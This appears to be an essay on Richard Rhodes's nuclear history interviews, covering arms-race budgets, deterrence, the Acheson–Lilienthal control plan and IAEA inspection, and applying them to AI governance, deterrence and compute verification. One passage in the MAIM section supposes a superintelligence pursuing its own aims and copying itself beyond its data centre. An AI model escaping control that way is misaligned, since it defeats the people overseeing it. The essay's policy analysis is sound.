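Rhodes told Walker that the best question nobody had ever asked him was why the two sides built so many weapons. He attributes the buildup more to budgets than to strategy.

The nuclear arms race grew so large partly because American officials misread the damage at Hiroshima. Those who flew there after the war saw grey broken roof tiles, just as they had in firebombed Tokyo, and some concluded that atomic bombs weren't decisive and that a war would take a lot of them. Planners then counted only blast damage, though nuclear weapons destroy cities mostly by fire. In Rhodes's example, a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon would blast buildings as far as the Capitol and burn everything out to the Beltway, Washington's ring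 road. (Lynn Eden, a sociologist who wrote a book on this omission, estimates that the fire would reach about four miles, which is still far but less than Rhodes claims.) Because they left out fire, planners arrived at figures like 60 weapons for Moscow.

Such figures suited the Air Force because more targets required more bombs, and more bombs required more bombers. By the mid-1950s it had 47% of the defence budget. The other services noticed and acquired nuclear weapons of their own. The Navy got missile submarines, and the Army got nuclear cannon and a 150-pound charge that two men could carry. Rhodes thinks one or two submarines would have been enough to deter the Soviets.

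Rhodes gives two reasons why planners left fire out of their damage estimates. The military couldn't predict fires reliably, because wartime firestorms had depended on the weather, and the Air Force saw that blast-only figures would help its budget. Eden puts more weight on habit, because planners had come out of the Second World War with good methods for estimating blast damage and kept improving them. These explanations could all be true, and none requires anyone to have lied, since the people doing the calculations had no reason to look for an error that suited them.

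Rhodes blames the growth of the Soviet arsenal on factories having to produce 120% of their target every year, including those that made warheads. He admits this sounds trivial, but if each year's output became the next year's target, production would double about every four years. The Cuban missile crisis also gave Soviet leaders a motive to build more weapons. In *Arsenals of Folly*, Rhodes describes a Soviet negotiator telling an American after the crisis that "you will never do this to us again", and a 25-year build-up followed.

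Rhodes overstates the size of nuclear stockpiles in his interviews. He told Patel that the Soviets had 75,000 weapons at the height of the Cold War, but that is closer to the total for the whole world, which the Federation of American Scientists puts at about 70,300 in 1986. The Soviets had around 40,000 then and the Americans around 23,000, so his remark to Walker that the Soviets built twice as many as the Americans is only a little high. In 2023 he said that 30,000 to 40,000 weapons remained, but the federation's estimate for that year was about 12,500.

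For decades China kept a few hundred nuclear weapons or fewer, on the theory that being able to destroy an enemy's largest cities is enough. The physics of the bomb did not require arsenals of tens of thousands.

AI governance readers have taken two warnings from *Arsenals of Folly*. Humiliating a rival can make it more determined, as it did the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis, and political and economic pressure distorts estimates of risk. The book opens with Chernobyl, and Soviet engineering students learned falsified odds of a reactor accident. The Air Force's calculations also suggest that a company or agency that will get more AI chips if a rival looks strong shouldn't be the only one estimating the rival's strength.

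### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, described nuclear deterrence in 1940, before anyone had a bomb. They could think of no shelter against such a weapon, and saw no protection except having one too and threatening to retaliate with it.

Rhodes thinks nuclear deterrence worked. He told both interviewers that deaths from war rose almost exponentially from the 18th century to 1943, when about 15 million people died, including victims of the Holocaust. After 1945 they fell to one or two million a year, fewer than die from smoking, and stayed there. He can't see what besides the bomb would explain the drop. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, rather than use nuclear weapons and risk a war with another nuclear power.

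The end of the world war is enough to explain the drop in deaths, since deaths also fell after 1918. Rhodes still has to explain why no third world war followed. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that one probably would not have happened even without nuclear weapons, because the winners of 1945 were fairly content with what they had and another conventional war was already terrible enough to deter them. He compared the bomb's added terror to the difference between jumping from a fifth-floor window and a fiftieth-floor one.

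Holloway's evidence gives Mueller some support. The New York Review of Books notes that Holloway found no reference to an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe in any Soviet document he saw. The early American arsenal also wasn't very frightening. Carnegie Quarterly counts nine weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Stalin knew from Fuchs how small the arsenal was, and he blockaded Berlin despite it. The bombers that Washington then sent to England as a warning weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, and Rhodes himself calls the move "a big bluff". So the bomb can't have contributed very much to the peace of the late 1940s.

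The post-war peace may also be due to chance, since large wars are rare and come at irregular intervals. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from the earlier pattern. The bomb may still have had an effect, but nobody can yet prove it by counting wars.

Walker put something like Mueller's objection to Rhodes, asking whether firebombing wasn't deterrent enough. Rhodes replied that before the atomic bomb, bombers had never carried enough firepower to break a whole society. I think many historians would say a better reply is that Europeans in 1939 remembered the trenches and expected terrible bombing, but fought anyway. The Cuban crisis also supports Rhodes, because both leaders had strong reasons to stand firm and both made concessions. Vietnam and Afghanistan support him less. Somebody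 chose to start those wars, so we can learn little from them about the disputes that nuclear threats may have settled before any fighting began. Nuclear weapons probably did make a war between the superpowers less likely, but the claim that they ended world war is much bigger, and the evidence isn't enough to establish it.

### The price

Rhodes has never presented this peace as safe. He told Walker that a nuclear exchange could have happened on some 13 occasions in the Cold War, and that the world got through them by "dumb luck" and the courage of a few officers. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. As Rhodes tells it, two of the three officers whose consent was needed wanted to fire, and the third refused. If each of the 13 incidents had a 5% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war every time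 was about one in two.

His forecast of a more than 10% chance of nuclear use within 50 years implies a yearly risk. If the risk p is the same every year, then

1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.10

so p is about 0.0021, or 0.2% a year. That is the least his forecast allows.

Rhodes described to Patel a simulated war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. About 20 million people die at once, smoke from the burning cities dims the sun, and up to two billion more people starve. If every first use of a bomb led to a war like that, a 0.2% yearly risk of a first use would mean an average of about four million deaths a year. If there would be two wars a century as deadly as the Second World War without the bomb, with 70 million dead in each, they would average 1.4 million deaths a year. On these very rough numbers, the bomb saves lives only if fewer than about one in three first uses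 grows into the larger war, assuming it would prevent both world wars.

We can't tell from the low death toll since 1945 whether relying on nuclear deterrence was a good bargain, because most of the harm, if it ever comes, will come all at once.

### Could states deter one another from building superintelligence?

Rhodes argued that the bomb ended up limiting national power, but he never applied that point to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, comes close with a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

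AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. It can use the system to undermine their security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by cyberattack, and a state that expects sabotage may decide not to build it.

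MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, and submarines make the threat believable because they would survive. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first, before its rival has finished its AI project. The United States had strong reasons to attack the Soviet bomb programme between 1945 and 1949, but it didn't. It had few bombs and very poor information. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme.

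Critics of MAIM have pressed both points. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubted that the arrangement would be stable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states couldn't observe one another's progress well enough. Outsiders can count chips but can't see better training methods. States that can't tell how far a rival has progressed may attack too late, or too early over a harmless project. Nuclear tests at least made it obvious when a country had the bomb. Rhodes liked one bomb scientist's idea of taking world leaders to a Pacific island every few years to watch an explosion, and suggested doing it annually.

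Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone approves, so it is better to add measures that make the threats stable. They seem right about the temptation, but it shows only that threats are likely, and several of the Cold War's near misses began with threats based on bad information.

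The other difficulty is that a nuclear weapon doesn't act by itself. Rhodes likes to say that these weapons are only machines, which people put together and can take apart. Deterrence therefore has to influence only the people who could launch them. MAIM could likewise influence the people deciding whether to build a superintelligence. Once they have built one that pursues its own aims, a threat against their country may not deter it, and if it has copied itself elsewhere, bombing its data centre won't stop it.

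Nuclear designers have been surprised too. In March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about five megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel. Rhodes has heard that one of the scientists, more than 20 miles away, panicked and crawled up the beach because the cloud looked as if it would never stop growing. The cloud did stop, because a bomb uses up or scatters its fuel in an instant, and the scientists could correct their calculations.

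## Could international control have worked for the bomb, and could it work for AI?

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark and reached Los Alamos at the end of 1943. His first serious question about the bomb was whether it was big enough, Oppenheimer recalled in a 1964 talk that appears in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). Bohr seems to have meant big enough to make war between great powers intolerable, so that governments would have to deal with one another differently.

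### Bohr's open world

Bohr had already seen something two-sided like this in physics. An electron behaves as a wave in some experiments and as a particle in others. No single experiment shows both, but physicists need both descriptions, which Bohr called complementary. Rhodes told Patel that Bohr and Oppenheimer saw the bomb in a similar way, as a terribly destructive weapon that might also end large-scale war. The analogy is imperfect because the wave and the particle exclude each other, while Bohr's hope depended on the danger. He needed governments to give up a great deal, and only frightened ones would give up that much.

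Bohr wanted the Americans and British to give up secrecy. He expected their alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and bomb material to become easier to make. Each side would then, he thought, assume the worst about whatever the other was hiding. In a memorandum of March 1945, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he argued that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control. He also thought timing mattered a great deal. If the Americans and British approached Stalin before they had a bomb, they would be consulting an ally, but waiting might give "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

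Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944 and failed to persuade him. Churchill thought of the bomb as a bigger explosive that changed nothing about war or diplomacy, and he wanted to keep it an Anglo-American secret. Bohr's way of talking can't have helped. Oppenheimer said even very wise men could easily not know what Bohr was talking about. Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August, and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. The two leaders discussed it at Hyde Park, New York, on 19 September. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordered inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, especially to the Russians.

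That order looks absurd now, because the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was already at Los Alamos. Bohr thought it would be enough, at first, to ask each ally what it would do if physics led to a bomb, as everyone could see it might. He wasn't proposing to give Stalin a design. Stalin knew about the project from his spies, so telling him about it would have given away little. It might also have achieved little, since he would probably have wanted a bomb anyway. But the kind of approach that Bohr warned against did go badly. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London (Rhodes remembers it as Geneva) hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets more pliable, and joked about having one in his pocket. The Soviets made a point of appearing unimpressed.

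Bohr sent his open letter on 9 June 1950, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb. He asked for "common knowledge about social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations" in every country, and he thought the countries that pioneered the technology should make the first offer. The Korean War began 16 days later, and governments did not act on his proposal.

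Patel asked Rhodes which political leader since the bomb had been the wisest. Rhodes praised Oppenheimer's post-war advice but said he had increasingly come to favour Bohr, who had taught Oppenheimer many of the ideas. He admires Bohr for trying to carry the openness of science into politics. He also credits Bohr and Isidor Rabi with starting the European physics laboratory CERN, partly to give Europe's physicists something exciting to do other than build weapons. Bohr deserves much of this praise for his forecasts, because he was right about the alliance, the arms race and the material. His remedy is harder to judge. Bohr knew that it required far more of Stalin, whose state ran on secrecy, than of Truman.

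### What the Acheson–Lilienthal board proposed

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to plan international control of the bomb. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which also included Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Rhodes thinks theirs is the only plan that makes real sense for international control without a world government. He told Patel that under the plan, each country would develop its own nuclear industry and admit inspectors whenever they wanted.

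In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from inspection but gave it up as the main safeguard. They concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons offered no prospect of security if nations kept running their own dangerous plants and the ban was enforced only by inspection.

The basic difficulty with inspection was that a country making reactor fuel and a country making bombs do most of the same things, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. A single uranium-separation plant would also need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as meters. Few good scientists would want such a job, which the board compared to enforcing Prohibition. Full-time inspectors would soon fall behind the field and wouldn't recognise a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

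So the board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, operate the plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium, and do the research on explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, later, run certain power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

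This makes inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its purpose, so an inspector doesn't have to find out what the uranium is for, as he would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. Barnard and colleagues called such a violation a "red light". The rule suited uranium because every bomb and reactor needed it (thorium can't sustain a chain reaction by itself), and in 1946 hardly anyone needed it for anything else.

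The fuel for the licensed power stations was a weaker point. The board meant to "denature" it by adding something that would make it useless in a bomb unless a country built a complicated plant to remove the additive. Soon afterwards, a group of scientists explained in a follow-up to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the public had misunderstood how much safety this could provide. Diluting works fairly well for uranium but does much less for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium.

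The Authority would have no real army, so a country could seize the plants on its soil. The board therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among the major powers and keep the stockpiles small. A seizure would alert other countries at once, and they could take over the plants on their own territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to significantly affect a war, though it might have its first few sooner. Within a decade, a few hydrogen bombs could destroy a middle-sized country, so this warning offered less safety.

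### Deterrence without weapons

Rhodes builds his own favourite idea on that warning time. Suppose no country has bombs but many know how to make them, and inspectors catch one country cheating. The others try diplomacy, then conventional war, and if neither works they build bombs too. He thinks they would have six months or perhaps a year to respond. Countries would still deter one another, but with their knowledge of how to make bombs instead of the bombs themselves.

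Patel objected that the Second World War took five years or more, so a country that spent its months talking and then fighting might find that the cheat had finished building first. Rhodes replied that the others would presumably be building too. He then compared the scheme to slowing the delivery of warheads. A missile takes about 30 minutes to get from Missouri to Moscow. If both sides store their warheads some miles from the missiles, and each can watch the other, an attack takes about three hours. He told Walker that moving things further and further apart would eventually extend that to six months.

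The reply answers part of the objection. Suppose every country needs time T to build its first bombs, and inspectors catch a cheat after a delay d. If the other countries start building at once, the cheat finishes at T and they finish at T + d, so the cheat is the only country with the bomb for a period d. If they first spend time n on diplomacy and war, that period grows to d + n. The others therefore have to start rebuilding on the day they catch the cheat, instead of taking Rhodes's steps one after another, as he first described them.

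Even a short lead could be dangerous, because a country with ten bombs could threaten the plants where its rivals are building theirs. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling expected every crisis in a disarmed world to become a race to rearm, with a strong temptation to strike first. A delay of six months would still protect far better against accidents and false alarms than one of 30 minutes, but it's less clear that it would protect better against a government that has planned its cheating carefully.

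### Why the Soviet Union said no

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. According to Rhodes, Baruch asked Oppenheimer where his army was. Under the version Baruch presented on 14 June 1946, violators were certain to be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

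Rhodes blames Baruch for that last condition, but the original plan was similar on this point. Acheson's committee wrote in its cover letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, or at any specific time. The Authority's first job was to survey and control raw materials, so under either version the Soviets would have admitted foreign geologists while only the Americans had bombs. The offer was already hard for the Soviets to accept, and Baruch made it harder by adding a punishment they couldn't block, in an organisation where the Americans could usually count on a majority.

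Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. He wanted to ban the bomb first, destroy all existing bombs within three months, and arrange controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to go first. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because it needed Soviet agreement.

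Rhodes told Patel that the board's plan "might have worked", but a few minutes later he said it would not have worked in 1946 "for sure", because nobody had the means of surveillance. He also said that no major power would accept another's monopoly, and that the Americans wouldn't have either. Probably no version of the plan would have worked with Stalin in charge and his own bomb programme at full speed. But the Americans could have offered to disarm by definite stages. The board expected the American monopoly to fade within five to 20 years, and it ended sooner, so they would have been bargaining with an advantage they were about to lose.

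### What governments did achieve

The world ended up with roughly the system the board had thought hopeless. Countries run their own reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors from the IAEA, founded in 1957, check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without bombs promised not to build any and got help with nuclear power in return. The nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, but Rhodes says they never seriously did. That nearly ended the treaty when it came up for renewal in 1995. Rhodes told Patel that the American diplomat Thomas Graham saved it by spending two years visiting governments; he told Walker much the same story about an Australian, Richard Butler.

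President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine have it. Rhodes attributes this to self-interest at least as much as to inspection. Swedish scientists who had worked on a bomb told him they no longer saw the point once a couple of Soviet hydrogen bombs could destroy Sweden. South Korea stopped for a time when the Americans threatened to withdraw their troops. So the board was too pessimistic about inspection for countries that could do without the bomb, but about right for determined ones such as Iraq, whose secret programme the inspectors missed, and North Korea, which expelled them in 2002.

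The IAEA is far weaker than Rhodes makes it sound. He told Patel that its inspectors can go anywhere without asking permission, except in North Korea, and that it accounts for all the world's warheads. But inspectors work under agreements with each government. Most countries have accepted an additional protocol that allows visits to undeclared sites at short notice, but a government can still turn the inspectors away. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

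The IAEA doesn't count warheads, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises choose which of their civil plants it may inspect. The worldwide sensors that Rhodes described belong to a different body, the test-ban organisation in Vienna, and they can't detect a bomb stored in a bunker.

Leaders came closest to abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986. Rhodes told Walker that Reagan proposed getting rid of them all, and that Gorbachev was willing if the Americans kept their work on space-based missile defence in the laboratory. Reagan's adviser Richard Perle warned that Congress would then stop funding the research, and Reagan refused the condition, although nobody knew how to build such a defence. Even if the two leaders had agreed, they had no detailed plan for verifying the deal, and nobody had asked Britain, France or China. But the following year they signed a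 treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, the month Patel's interview came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee projects above some level of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use could help a lot.

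No such authority exists in December 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, but neither can carry out inspections. The European Commission comes closest to an international inspector. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. It can't do this for models that Chinese or American companies keep out of Europe.

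OpenAI's leaders proposed the kind of arrangement the 1946 board rejected, in which rivals continue the dangerous work and outsiders check it. Applied to AI, the board's own approach would mean one international laboratory with the sole right to train the most powerful models. Inspectors wouldn't have to judge the motives of anyone else who trained one, because the training itself would be a violation. But the people in charge of that laboratory would have extraordinary power. The board planned to protect against seizure by spreading the plants around. That would help less with AI, because a country that seized a finished model could use it at once.

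International control needs something physical to guard. Rhodes told Patel that designing a bomb has never been the real problem: "You could make one with wooden boxes if you wanted to." The hard part is getting the fissile material, which he thinks is fortunate because people can protect it. For AI, the nearest equivalent is compute. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide.

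Chips are a less reliable warning sign than uranium, though. Hardly anyone needed uranium in 1946, but more than a billion people use AI, and the chips that serve them can also train new models. An inspector who finds a data centre must still work out what it is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six ways to find out without exposing companies' secrets, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. The methods are largely independent, so anyone cheating would have to beat several at once, but engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

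Inspectors would also have to decide how much computing should prompt scrutiny. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold California lawmakers chose in 2025 to define a frontier model. An inspector who looked only for training runs above that threshold would have missed some of the year's most capable models. Kaplan added that outsiders' public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

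Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a given level of ability takes 10^26 operations now, then after n years it takes

10^26 / 6^n

At realistic efficiency, performing 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two years later, reaching the same ability in that time would take about 900 chips, and after four years about 25. Nobody knows whether the number will keep falling at that rate, but even half that rate would soon make a fixed threshold useless.

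Nothing like this has happened to fissile material. Designers learned to use less of it in each bomb, but the physics of the chain reaction limits how little they can use. Enrichment did get easier. The board noted in 1946 that the enormous size of the Oak Ridge plants was "not a law of nature", and Pakistan later used centrifuges to enrich uranium in much smaller plants. That took decades, so inspectors had time to adapt.

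Compute is still worth guarding. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies also need it to run their models in large numbers. Limits on a country's total stock of chips might therefore remain effective longer than limits on a single training run. Researchers at MIRI proposed a stricter treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research on algorithms, because better ones would undermine that limit. The 1946 board designed its plan to avoid restricting research, because it thought any such effort was doomed.

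Better algorithms also weaken Bohr's case for openness. He could recommend openness about nuclear physics because a country that knew all of it still needed years to make the material for a bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that what the Americans would have to reveal in the first talks might cut a well-equipped rival's work from five years to four. In AI, someone who learns a better method can use fewer chips, perhaps few enough to hide. Inspectors would therefore have to tell governments enough about one another's data centres to reassure them, while keeping much of what they learned there secret.
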